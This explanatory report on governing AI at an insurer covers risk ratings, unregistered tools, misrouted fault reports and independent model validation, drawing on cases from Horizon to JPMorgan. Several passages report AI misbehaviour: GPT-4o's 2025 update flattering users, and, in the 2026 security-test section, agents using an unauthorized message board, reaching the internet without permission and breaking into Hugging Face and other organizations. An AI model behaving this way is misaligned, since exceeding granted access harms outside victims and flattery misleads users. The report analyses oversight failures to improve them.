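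Several agencies defended lower ratings by pointing to human judgement. In one entry, the Department of Homeland Security stated that results "can only be utilized for investigative leads", without explaining how analysts weigh a match. Das and colleagues object that tools that rank or flag cases affect outcomes before anyone reviews the cases, because they determine who gets a quick decision and who gets close scrutiny. Agencies rated almost half of such tools high-impact.

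A high-impact rating didn't guarantee a careful assessment either, so an intake form can identify the right cases and still give experts little information about them. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 45% of the high-impact uses already in operation, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of those 102 blanks. Agencies reported established training for the tool's operators in only 18.1% of the entries where an answer was required.

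### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves a similar decision to private employers. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly independent audit of the results by sex and race and publish a summary. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters give more weight to interviews, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether they do.

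For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for published audits and found 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies track job applicants with software, which often includes automated screening.

The gap doesn't prove that most of the other companies broke the law, since some of their tools may not meet the law's definition. The earlier study *Null Compliance* (2024) coined its title phrase for cases where a missing audit could mean either that an employer is ignoring the law or that it has decided its tool isn't covered.

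The city department that enforces the law did little to settle the question. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

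Based on the 32 audits, if the insurer has low ratings rechecked by people with no more expertise than those who assigned them, the recheck may find almost no errors and make the ratings look more reliable than they are.

### Uses that change after approval

A correct rating can become wrong if the AI or the way people use it changes. The motor team might extend the windscreen agent to stolen cars, or the supplier might replace the underlying model. Handlers who almost never find a mistake might stop reading the agent's decisions, which would remove the human oversight that justified the low rating. These changes would require a new proposal only if the company had made that a condition of approval.

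The OCC framework suggests that banks assess a use both before deployment and when it changes materially, as Morrison Foerster explains. But if the motor team decides what counts as material, it is rating itself again. The insurer can instead name specific events that trigger a new review:

- the tool gets a new permission or access to a new database
- the supplier changes the model
- the tool starts handling a different type of claim or customer
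- the number of cases doubles
- the team removes or shortens a human check

The IT department can enforce some of these triggers without relying on the team's memory, for example by refusing new permissions until intake has updated the rating. A supplier may change its model without telling customers, so the purchasing contract should require notice. For small model updates, it may be enough to run a standard set of test claims and do a full review only if the results get worse.

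Provisional ratings also need an expiry date. Das and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security was already using a résumé-screening tool whose potential impacts, according to its entry, would be identified in a later impact assessment. The insurer could let a pilot run for three months on a provisional rating, then switch it off automatically unless someone has completed the assessment.

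### Tools that never go through intake

Some AI uses have no rating because nobody registered them. The US Small Business Administration used a machine-learning tool to look for fraud in pandemic loans as early as 2021, but published its first AI inventory only in spring 2026, according to FedScoop. It had an internal list of 21 uses in 2024, so its failure was partly that it didn't publish what it had recorded.

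New York City still has no complete inventory of its AI tools. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare which tools they use and assesses risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis". An agency can therefore avoid review by not declaring a tool or not volunteering for an assessment.

Companies seem to have the same problem. In a survey for Dubai Future Foundation and IBM's *AI in Motion* (2026), nearly seven in ten executives said they couldn't fully see which AI their teams were using. IBM sells tools for governing AI, so it has an interest in this finding, but the figure is plausible. Some staff hide their use of AI, and others don't realize an update has added an AI feature to software they already had.

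General-purpose assistants are harder to handle because a company can register the tool without recording what employees use it for. In the federal inventory's separate file on commercial AI, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file contained no questions about the data or oversight involved in each use. At the insurer, one employee might use the assistant to shorten a memo and another to rank job applicants, so a single rating for the assistant would be too strict for the memo or too lenient for the ranking.

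Registering every prompt would be impractical, so the insurer could approve the assistant for everyday work and require a separate proposal whenever staff want to use it for decisions about individual people, payments or access to care. To find undeclared tools, the insurer can compare its inventory with software purchases, expense claims and records of which AI services its computers contact. These sources won't reveal everything, since an employee can still use AI on a personal phone.

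### Checking the low ratings

Full reviews can show that a rating was too high. To find ratings that were too low, experts have to examine some proposals that the questionnaire sent to light review.

Suppose 270 of the insurer's 300 yearly proposals get low ratings, and 20 of those should have gone to full review. The experts pick 30 low-rated proposals at random and spend three hours on each, checking the tool's actual permissions and talking to the people who use it. This takes 90 hours and would find about two wrong ratings on average. The experts would have about a 9% chance of finding none. If they found none, they still could not rule out, at the 95% confidence level, that as many as 24 of the 270 ratings were wrong.

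As with claim decisions, the experts should add targeted checks to the random ones. Good candidates are proposals rated low only because the team promised human review, and uses whose rating has fallen since the previous year. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies give a reason for every reclassification and keep earlier versions of their answers. A reviewer could then see whether the tool changed or only its description.

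When experts find a wrong rating, they should also find out why the questionnaire didn't prevent it. For example, if several teams thought a tool that sends emails didn't "take actions", the question needs rewording, and the experts should recheck every proposal with the same answer. This could correct more ratings than another month of spot checks.

The insurer also has to keep registration from becoming so slow or risky that teams start using tools without registering them. If every doubtful answer leads to a six-week review, the experts' queue will grow. A team that corrects its own answers should be able to keep a low-risk tool running during the review, but a tool that can make payments or refuse claims should stop until the review is finished.

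## How problems fail to reach the right person

The insurer's calculations so far assume that every flag a handler raises reaches an expert who can act on it. In practice, a report can be misrouted, meaning that it reaches the person able to deal with the problem too late, in unusable form, or not at all. Only a fault that somebody has noticed can be misrouted, so these losses add to those from faults that nobody notices.

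### Six breaks in the path

| Where the path breaks | Example at the insurer | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| The user stays silent | A handler deletes an invented exclusion from a letter and tells nobody | A finished letter |
| The report goes to the wrong team | A handler tells the IT helpdesk that the assistant cites last year's policy, and the helpdesk reinstalls the software | A closed IT ticket |
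| The report lacks needed information | A ticket reads "AI got the claim wrong", with no letter or policy number attached | A ticket awaiting details |
| Support staff relabel the fault as user error | The helpdesk can't reproduce a summary that left out a doctor's report, and tells the handler to write clearer instructions | A closed training issue |
| The experts lack authority | An engineer confirms that the windscreen agent overpays but can't suspend it | A confirmed fault, still open |
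| The answer never returns | Experts repair the document store, but nobody tells the handlers to reopen the claims they wrongly refused | A resolved fault |

In four of these six cases, the company's records look like finished work.

Small losses at each point add up. The insurer's 500 claims handlers raise 600 correct flags a month. Suppose each flag has a 90% chance of meeting each of four conditions: it goes to the right team, it contains what the experts need, it isn't marked "user error", and it reaches somebody with the power to act. Only about 394 of the 600 would lead to a correction. Training handlers to spot more faults would not recover the other 206.

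### Staff who notice and stay silent

A handler who corrects a faulty letter may not report it because they are busy, or because reporting an AI mistake can mean admitting to having used AI, which many employees avoid. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden their use and presented AI-generated work as their own, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. If the two answers were unrelated, about a third of these employees would have done both.

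The insurer's handlers have less to hide, because the company gave them the assistant. But a handler who pasted a medical report into a personal chatbot would have to admit that before reporting the chatbot's error. The company is more likely to hear about such errors if it promises not to punish people who report their own.

The best measurements of unreported errors come from hospitals, where investigators can compare incident reports with patients' records. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this for Medicare patients in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed patients. According to hospital administrators, staff had not considered another 61% reportable, and the remaining 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this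 time. In a 2025 follow-up on patients treated in 2018, the inspector general found that hospitals had still failed to capture half of such events.

Fear of punishment therefore can't explain most of the failures to report in the 2012 figures. People who don't think an event is reportable won't report it, however safe they feel. The insurer's handlers may likewise assume that a letter they have already corrected is no longer a problem. The company needs to tell them that a corrected fault still counts, and make reporting it quick enough to do fifteen times a day. The experiment by Hathaway and colleagues suggests that the company should also avoid penalizing reports.

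### Wrong team, missing facts

Family doctors refer patients to specialists much as handlers send flags to experts, and researchers have measured how often those referrals are mistaken. In one study, specialists judged nearly a third of 222 referrals possibly or definitely inappropriate. *Understanding the factors that affect the appropriateness of rheumatology referrals* reports a similar rate in a larger sample, 31% (844 of 2,765). *Ear, Nose and Throat (ENT) disease diagnostic error in low-resource health care* reports a rate of 57% (777 of 1,372) at a teaching hospital.

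However, "inappropriate" covers several different failures. Doctors at lower-level hospitals could have treated 523 of the 777 ear, nose and throat patients, and another 186 should have tried medical treatment first. Only three had a problem outside the specialty. Most of the referring doctors had picked the right department but referred the patient too soon, so they needed a higher escalation threshold.

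*The nature of inappropriate referrals to wellness services in primary care setting* classed 337 of 966 referrals (35%) in Qatar as inappropriate. Most of these, 230, lacked the required assessment form, and another 69 had skipped an intermediate review. Software that blocks referrals without the form could prevent most of these failures, while more medical training for the doctors would do little about missing forms.

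Expertise in one field also does not guarantee good referrals to another. In *Adequacy of electronic and in-person referrals to endocrinology*, hospital specialists sent the least adequate referrals, which often fell short for administrative reasons, such as the patient living outside the hospital's area. At the teaching hospital, the odds of a referral being inappropriate were about a third higher if it came from within the hospital's own complex. The insurer's local leads may know a lot about AI and still not know which central team looks after the document store.

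These rates describe only the referrals that arrived. Mehrotra, Forrest and Lin (2011) reviewed American research and found that doctors' differing thresholds for referring patients led to both too many and too few referrals. Many referrals came with no information, and others with too little for a medical decision. Afterwards, family doctors often didn't know whether the patient had seen the specialist or what the specialist had recommended.

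Missing information is a bigger obstacle with AI faults than with most medical complaints. A specialist can examine a patient again, but a language model may give a different answer to the same request an hour later. An expert investigating the fault needs the original output, the handler's instructions, the documents the assistant retrieved and the model version. Few handlers could supply all of these from memory. A "report" button inside the assistant could attach them automatically, so the handler would only have to write one sentence about what looks wrong.

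The same button can send every report to a single address, so that handlers don't have to choose a team. The company should then test the address, as auditors tested New York's hotline for complaints under the hiring law. It could submit a few invented reports each month and measure how long they take to reach the right expert.

### Horizon: software faults treated as branch errors

The UK Post Office had several layers of support for its accounting system, Horizon, and still blamed its users for software faults. Fujitsu supplied and supported the system, which the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches under contract, generally had to cover shortfalls with their own money. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

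The High Court's judgment in *Bates v Post Office* on the "Horizon issues" (2019) describes four lines of support. On the first line, the Post Office's helpline took questions about running a branch, while Fujitsu's helpdesk took technical ones. The second line handled harder calls. Fujitsu specialists on the third line diagnosed software faults, and developers on the fourth changed the code. A subpostmaster with a shortfall therefore had to decide whether to report a business problem or a technical one before anyone knew which it was.

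Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, called for help 91 times as unexplained losses grew to about £25,000. His case did reach the third line of support, where a Fujitsu specialist looked at the branch's records in February 2004. The specialist found no evidence of a system fault and attributed the discrepancies to a mismatch between the branch's recorded transactions and its declared cash. The Post Office sued Castleton and won, and the legal costs bankrupted him.

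Yet the third line knew of faults that could cause errors in a branch's accounts. In a 2006 support ticket, a specialist wrote that one of them had "been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". In 2010, staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed another fault, which had affected about 60 branches. One risk they noted was that branches might use it to dispute their own shortfalls.

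The judge found that software bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts and that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions.

Communication broke down when support staff treated the lack of a known software fault as evidence that the branch had made a mistake. It broke down again when specialists confirmed faults but other subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls did not hear about it. A fifth line of support would not have fixed either problem.

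The insurer's helpdesk could easily make the same mistake. If the assistant produces a correct summary when the helpdesk repeats a handler's request, that is weak evidence that the handler made an error. The helpdesk should be able to close such a case as "cause unknown", and an expert should review the unexplained cases every week. One missing doctor's report might be the handler's fault, but ten across different offices are a good reason to examine the assistant. The insurer should also publish confirmed faults where every handler can see them.

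### Experts who could not stop a decision

NASA's engineers told managers within days that they were worried about the space shuttle *Columbia*, but could not get the evidence they needed to show the worry was justified. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, and analysts saw the impact on film the next day. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. The US military might have been able to take them, but NASA never obtained any.

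The team assessing the damage sent its request for pictures through the engineering department at Johnson Space Center instead of through the managers in charge of the flight. This made the pictures look like something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. On 22 January, the chair of the mission management team asked colleagues whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures, but she did not ask the damage team. She found no requirement and ended the effort to get them.

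Rodney Rocha, an engineer on the damage team, wrote an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it, and later told the board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. According to the board, a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early.

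The engineers' request for pictures went wrong first because it took the wrong route, but the right route might not have been enough. The managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they asked for pictures, and the engineers wanted the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. The board pointed out that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, whereas NASA normally expected proof that it was safe.

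An analyst at the insurer could get stuck in the same way. Suppose the analyst suspects that the windscreen agent underpays older customers, but the claims manager will share the payment records only with someone who can already show a pattern. The insurer could let its experts start a small investigation on suspicion alone, with up to 20 hours of staff time and access to the relevant records. It could require stronger evidence only for costly decisions, such as shutting the agent down for a month.

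OpenAI gave favourable data more weight than its expert testers' reservations when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that before it released a model update, some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so the testers had only their impressions to set against these results. OpenAI launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

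The users' approval was poor evidence against sycophancy. People often enjoy flattery, so the behaviour that should have stopped the launch could improve the model's results in a trial that counted how many users liked it. The update had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In this case the doubts reached people with the authority to act on them, but in a form that was easy to overrule, and the testers could not block the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative signals, even when user data look good. Testers' hunches will sometimes be wrong, and a company could release very little if every hunch halted a release. A compromise would be to let two testers who share a doubt delay a release for a fixed period,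 such as a week, while somebody designs a test for it.

### Slow warnings about AI agents in 2026

Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs well before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security tests in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff traced the activity to the message board but decided the test did not have to stop.

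The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The internal team had first seen the message board in use more than a month earlier, but the leaders responsible for handling the incident did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Staff repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed.

*Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes how the company noticed the break-in itself, largely with the help of its own AI. Hugging Face published the news on 16 July. OpenAI got another alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests. It made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, notified the company, and disclosed its own involvement on 21 July, about seven weeks after the first observation.

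The warnings from May and June seem to have failed for different reasons. The internal team's observations in May never reached the people who led the response in July. The June alert reached staff who could decide whether to continue the test, but they misjudged the situation. A better reporting route might have helped in May, but the on-call staff in June already had a clear alert and needed a rule for when to stop a test, or someone more expert to ask. OpenAI is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

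The outside investigation by the evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, does not establish who noticed what. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour and excluded the effectiveness of the company's own investigation.

Anthropic learned about its break-ins because it checked its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Staff started reviewing records of the company's security tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The company notified its testing partner and the three affected organizations on 27 July, and the two organizations it reached had not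 noticed anything.

Nobody knew for about three months, but once somebody looked, word reached the victims in four days. The search missed an incident from January. Anthropic reported in September that staff had found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The easiest lesson for the insurer to apply is to connect reports across teams. Whoever opens an incident could ask all the central experts and local leads whether they have seen anything similar, and search old tickets for the same symptoms. Somebody should also read other companies' disclosures and check whether the same problems could have happened at the insurer.

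### Martha's Rule: a route past the hierarchy

Castleton and Rocha had both told the people they were supposed to tell, and neither had an accepted way to take their concerns further. English hospitals have created one with Martha's Rule, named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021. It lets patients, relatives and staff request a rapid review if they believe a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff can request the review from a different team.

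People had made more than 19,000 calls by July 2026, with a record 1,678 in that month, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). Detailed results for the period from September 2024 to March 2026 appear in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026):

| Caller | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives and carers | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
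| Patients | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All callers | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to other changes in treatment. Calls from staff were the most likely to identify a deteriorating patient, but calls from relatives identified more than twice as many such patients because relatives made five times as many calls.

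Hospitals already have a formal escalation threshold, an early warning score based on measurements such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score would not have triggered a review, yet 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment.

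NHS England advises caution with these figures, which it did not collect to compare methods of escalation. There was also no comparison group, and ward staff might have treated some of the patients a few hours later anyway. The figures are decent evidence that a direct route finds problems the usual threshold misses, but not of how many lives it saves.

There have been few calls so far, though specialists could reasonably worry about being swamped, because two-thirds of the calls did not concern acute deterioration. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, between five and six per site. With about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month nationally, that is roughly one call per 1,300 admissions. Seven hospital trusts also tried the rule in their emergency departments between September 2025 and March 2026. They received 69 calls in total and needed no additional clinical staff.

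Use is growing, though. Each reporting site received fewer than two calls in September 2024, and the monthly rate has roughly tripled since then. The new calls seem less likely to concern acute deterioration. Up to December 2025, 34% of calls did, according to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026). Subtracting those figures from the March totals gives about 26% for the first three months of 2026. But the share of calls that changed treatment stayed between 18% and 19%, so the extra calls have been about as useful as the earlier ones. Capacity could still become a problem. An interim independent evaluation identified it as a challenge, according to Healthcare Conferences UK's *Martha’s Rule*.

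Calls about other matters take up time, but many have some value. Callers raised 3,340 other clinical concerns, including 494 about medication and 392 about delayed tests. Another 3,360 calls were about communication, including plans for leaving hospital. Ward staff might prevent some of those calls by explaining their decisions better.

The volume is probably low partly because the rule is meant for people whose concerns have gone unanswered. The insurer could set the same condition. Handlers would report a fault in the normal way, and could call a central expert directly if they had no answer after two working days or if a serious fault was still affecting customers. If they called about 2% of their 5,550 monthly flags, the experts would get 111 calls a month. At 20 minutes each, these would take 37 hours, compared with the 1,850 hours the flags already take. Some calls would lead to much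 longer investigations, but those are the cases the insurer most needs to hear about.

The condition keeps the direct line from becoming a second queue for ordinary questions. The line will not work if the expert who answers has no more power than the helpdesk, so the expert should be able to pause the AI for the affected product and be required to tell the caller what happened.

Staff made only 14% of the calls under Martha's Rule. This may be largely because they have other ways to get help, but relatives also don't risk annoying a manager by calling. The insurer's customers are in a similar position. A customer who gets a refusal letter can look for the exclusion in the policy and has good reason to complain if it isn't there. The letter could include a phone number for someone outside the claims department who can have the decision checked without relying on the AI.

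## Experts with the independence and power to compel change

An employee on the insurer's phone line may agree that a letter is wrong but be unable to get the assistant fixed. The engineers who worried about *Columbia* and the testers who doubted GPT-4o had the same difficulty. Banks have worked on this problem longer than most organizations because they lend and trade using statistical models that can be wrong for years before causing losses. They treat the problem as one of managing model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used.

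From April 2011 to April 2026, the main American guidance on model risk was a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is the covering letter. The full text, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote jointly, is in the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guiding principle is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. Most of this review happens during validation, which examines whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie.

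### Who does what

SR 11-7 divides the work among more groups than the four described at the start, mainly because it separates the people who answer for a model from the people who build it:

| Role | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developers | State the model's purpose, justify its data and method, test it under ordinary and extreme conditions, document its limits |
| Owners, usually in a business unit | Answer for the model's use and performance, report new or changed models, get them validated |
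| Users | Keep to the intended use, give feedback, document cases where they override the model |
| Validators | Test the model before first use and afterwards, report weaknesses, press for changes |
| Risk-control staff | Set and monitor limits, manage the validation process, restrict a model's use if necessary |
| Internal audit | Check that everyone follows the policy and that validators are competent and objective |
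| Senior management | Assign competent staff, act promptly on findings, report significant model risk to the board |
| Board of directors | Approve the policy, decide how much model risk is acceptable |

Auditors check whether validations happen on time and whether validators have the right incentives to report what they find, but they don't repeat the validators' work. An auditor who has helped validate models should not take part in auditing the whole system.

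The bank also keeps an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry covers the model's purpose, its actual use, any restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned validations. Each entry should also list the model's inputs, including other models. If eleven models use the same forecast of house prices, one bad forecast makes all eleven wrong, and nobody would see this by validating them one at a time.

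The agencies expected useful criticism from users but warned against relying on it. Users may not challenge a model that hardly affects their results, and they are less likely to question an error in their favour. At the insurer, a claims department with a cost target will probably notice sooner if the assistant pays too much than if it refuses too many claims. Customers have the opposite bias. An error that suits both sides, such as a fast settlement based on a medical record the assistant should not have opened, may go unreported until someone independent looks for it.

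### A credit model with one condition missing

Under SR 11-7, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators need a reason to report faults, the skill to find them, and the power to get them corrected.

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which small businesses will fail to repay their loans. It plans to lend $2 billion to the applicants with the best scores and expects to earn $50 million a year before losses. The model predicts that 2% of the loans will default each year. If the bank loses 60% of each defaulted loan, defaults will cost $24 million a year and leave a profit of $26 million. But the developers built the model with data from five years of steady growth. In a recession, 5% of the same borrowers would default, which would cost $60 million and turn the profit into a loss of $10 million.

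SR 11-7 lists three elements of a full validation, and each could expose the problem. In a review of conceptual soundness, the validator asks whether the data represent the conditions the bank will face. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened, ideally on older, downturn-era loans that the developers did not use. Ongoing monitoring would reveal the problem later, once defaults exceeded the prediction. A good validator would report the weakness before launch, and risk-control staff could cap lending at $500 million until the developers had rebuilt the model. A recession would then cost the bank $2.5 million a year instead of $10 million.

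Without the right incentives, the validator plays down the weakness she finds. She reports to the head of small-business lending, whose bonus depends on new loans, and the launch is a week away. Her report mentions that the model "may be less accurate in stressed conditions" and recommends no cap. SR 11-7's remedies for this include separating validators from developers and tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews.

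A validator may be completely independent and able to block the launch but lack competence. He checks that the code matches the documentation, repeats the developers' tests, gets the same results and approves the model in good faith. But repeating a test on data from good years only confirms that the developers calculated the results correctly.

A validator who lacks influence can report the weakness clearly and recommend the cap, but the head of lending may agree, promise to rebuild the model next year, and still lend the full $2 billion. Under SR 11-7, until a model's significant deficiencies are resolved, a bank should either not use the model or use it only under tight constraints. Someone must therefore be able to impose those constraints on a senior manager who doesn't want them.

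In each case the bank can show an auditor a signed validation report, so the auditor would have to look further to tell the cases apart. If the validator softened her conclusions under pressure, earlier drafts may contain stronger ones. To test competence, the bank could ask a second validator to repeat a sample of reviews, or plant a known error in a test model. Influence is the easiest to check. The agencies suggested looking for cases where validation led the bank to change a model or restrict its use. If a bank has done 200 validations and has no such cases, either its models are unusually good or its validators have little influence.

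The three conditions also conflict with each other. A model's developers usually understand it best, and someone distant enough to be objective may need months to learn it. SR 11-7 therefore lets developers and users do part of the validation, as long as an independent person reviews that work critically and runs additional tests. The insurer could use the same compromise. Its twelve experts, who built the assistant, could run the tests, but someone else should choose some of the test cases and decide whether the results are good enough.

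### JPMorgan's 2012 losses

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase approved a badly flawed risk model for its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The bank already had an independent model review group, and SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. That year the CIO lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default.

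In early 2013, a task force of JPMorgan managers and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations each published a detailed account, the subcommittee's under the title *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The model they describe calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose in a day. At the 95% level JPMorgan used, actual losses should exceed the estimate on about one day in twenty.

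In January 2012, the CIO's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. The CIO then switched to the new model, and its VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not become any safer.

One quantitative specialist in London had developed the model. According to the bank's task force, he had never built a VaR model before and had asked for more support than he got. He reported to the trading side of the CIO, which wanted a lower VaR. After the approval, he also ran the model.

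The task force found that the model review group had focused on the mathematics and on test results from the CIO itself. The reviewers did not compare the new model's output with the old one's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They also accepted limited back-testing (checking a model's past predictions against actual results). The CIO had pressed for quick approval, and the task force found some evidence that this hurried the reviewers.

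The reviewers did spot one serious weakness. Staff calculated VaR by hand on spreadsheets, a process the reviewers called "error prone", according to the trade publication CFO. They approved the model on condition that the CIO automate the process, but nobody checked whether the CIO had done so, and it never did.

The spreadsheets contained an arithmetic mistake that made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. To measure a price movement, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. Since the sum of two values is twice their average, this halved every movement. If a value rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, when the correct result was 10/105, or 9.5%. The model also treated some rarely traded contracts as stable because their recorded prices stayed the same for days, when there had been few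 trades to update them.

A comparison with the old model would have shown reviewers a sudden halving that somebody had to explain, though it would not have identified the wrong formula. The comparison required little expertise. The reviewers knew enough mathematics to assess the theory but didn't examine how people would operate the model every day, so the failure in competence was partly a failure to apply what they knew.

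The CIO had other warnings. According to the Senate report, it exceeded its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012. Managers often responded by raising a limit or disputing the measurement. In February, a different measure indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to what it eventually lost. A CIO risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The VaR model made the losses easier to overlook, but managers might have dismissed a correct VaR too.

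The CIO's risk managers were poorly placed to resist. CFO's account of the task force report describes a risk committee that rarely met and risk managers who did not feel independent enough to challenge the office. In early 2012, the CIO had also appointed a new chief risk officer, who was learning the job while the traders built up their positions.

JPMorgan went back to the old model in May and corrected its published figures, raising the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

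In July 2012, JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the Chief Investment Office's "judgment, execution and escalation" poor. But the bank's managers were investigating their own company, with help from outside lawyers. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, doubted that hiring the lawyers removed the bias while JPMorgan employees directed the work, as reported in Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013). The Senate investigators could demand documents and were much harder on senior management. They also drew on the bank's findings about the model, so the two reports' agreement on technical points is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

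Bank examiners didn't stop the model either. According to the Senate report, JPMorgan told the OCC in advance that the change would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, and the OCC raised no questions at the time. In 2013 the bank paid American and British regulators about $920 million in penalties.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

A bank can also make a risk disappear from its reports by changing one assumption in an existing model. Silicon Valley Bank did this in April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Its model showed that the bank was exceeding its limit for this risk.

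The model depended on how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. Deposits that stay for years at a low interest rate become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds. Analysts measure this sensitivity to rates with duration, roughly the percentage change in value for each percentage point change in interest rates.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, $90 billion in deposits and $10 billion in equity. If the assets have a duration of 4, a rise of two percentage points in interest rates cuts their value by 8%, or $8 billion. If the deposits have a duration of 2, the value of what the bank owes falls by 4%, or $3.6 billion, so its equity falls by $4.4 billion, or 44%. If analysts decide that the deposits have a duration of 3, the value of what it owes falls by $5.4 billion, and equity falls by only 26%. A bank with a limit of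 30% would go from breaching the limit to meeting it without changing its assets or deposits.

Silicon Valley Bank based its longer deposit duration on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers found the change poorly supported. The bank's deposits had grown quickly, so there was little history to learn from, and rising rates tend to make customers move their money sooner. Many of its customers were technology companies that were spending their cash. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and the bank failed the next day.

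The bank had exceeded its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and for about eight months of 2022 it had no chief risk officer. Federal Reserve supervisors saw weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk, but didn't issue a formal finding on its interest-rate modelling until November 2022.

Under SR 11-7, banks should validate material changes to a model just as they validate new models. The experiences of Silicon Valley Bank and JPMorgan suggest a stricter rule for a change that brings a bank back under a limit. An independent reviewer should approve the change before it takes effect, and managers should see results from both the old and new versions for several months. The insurer would need such a rule if its claims department redefined "serious error" in the same month that the assistant exceeded its error limit.

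### What changed in April 2026

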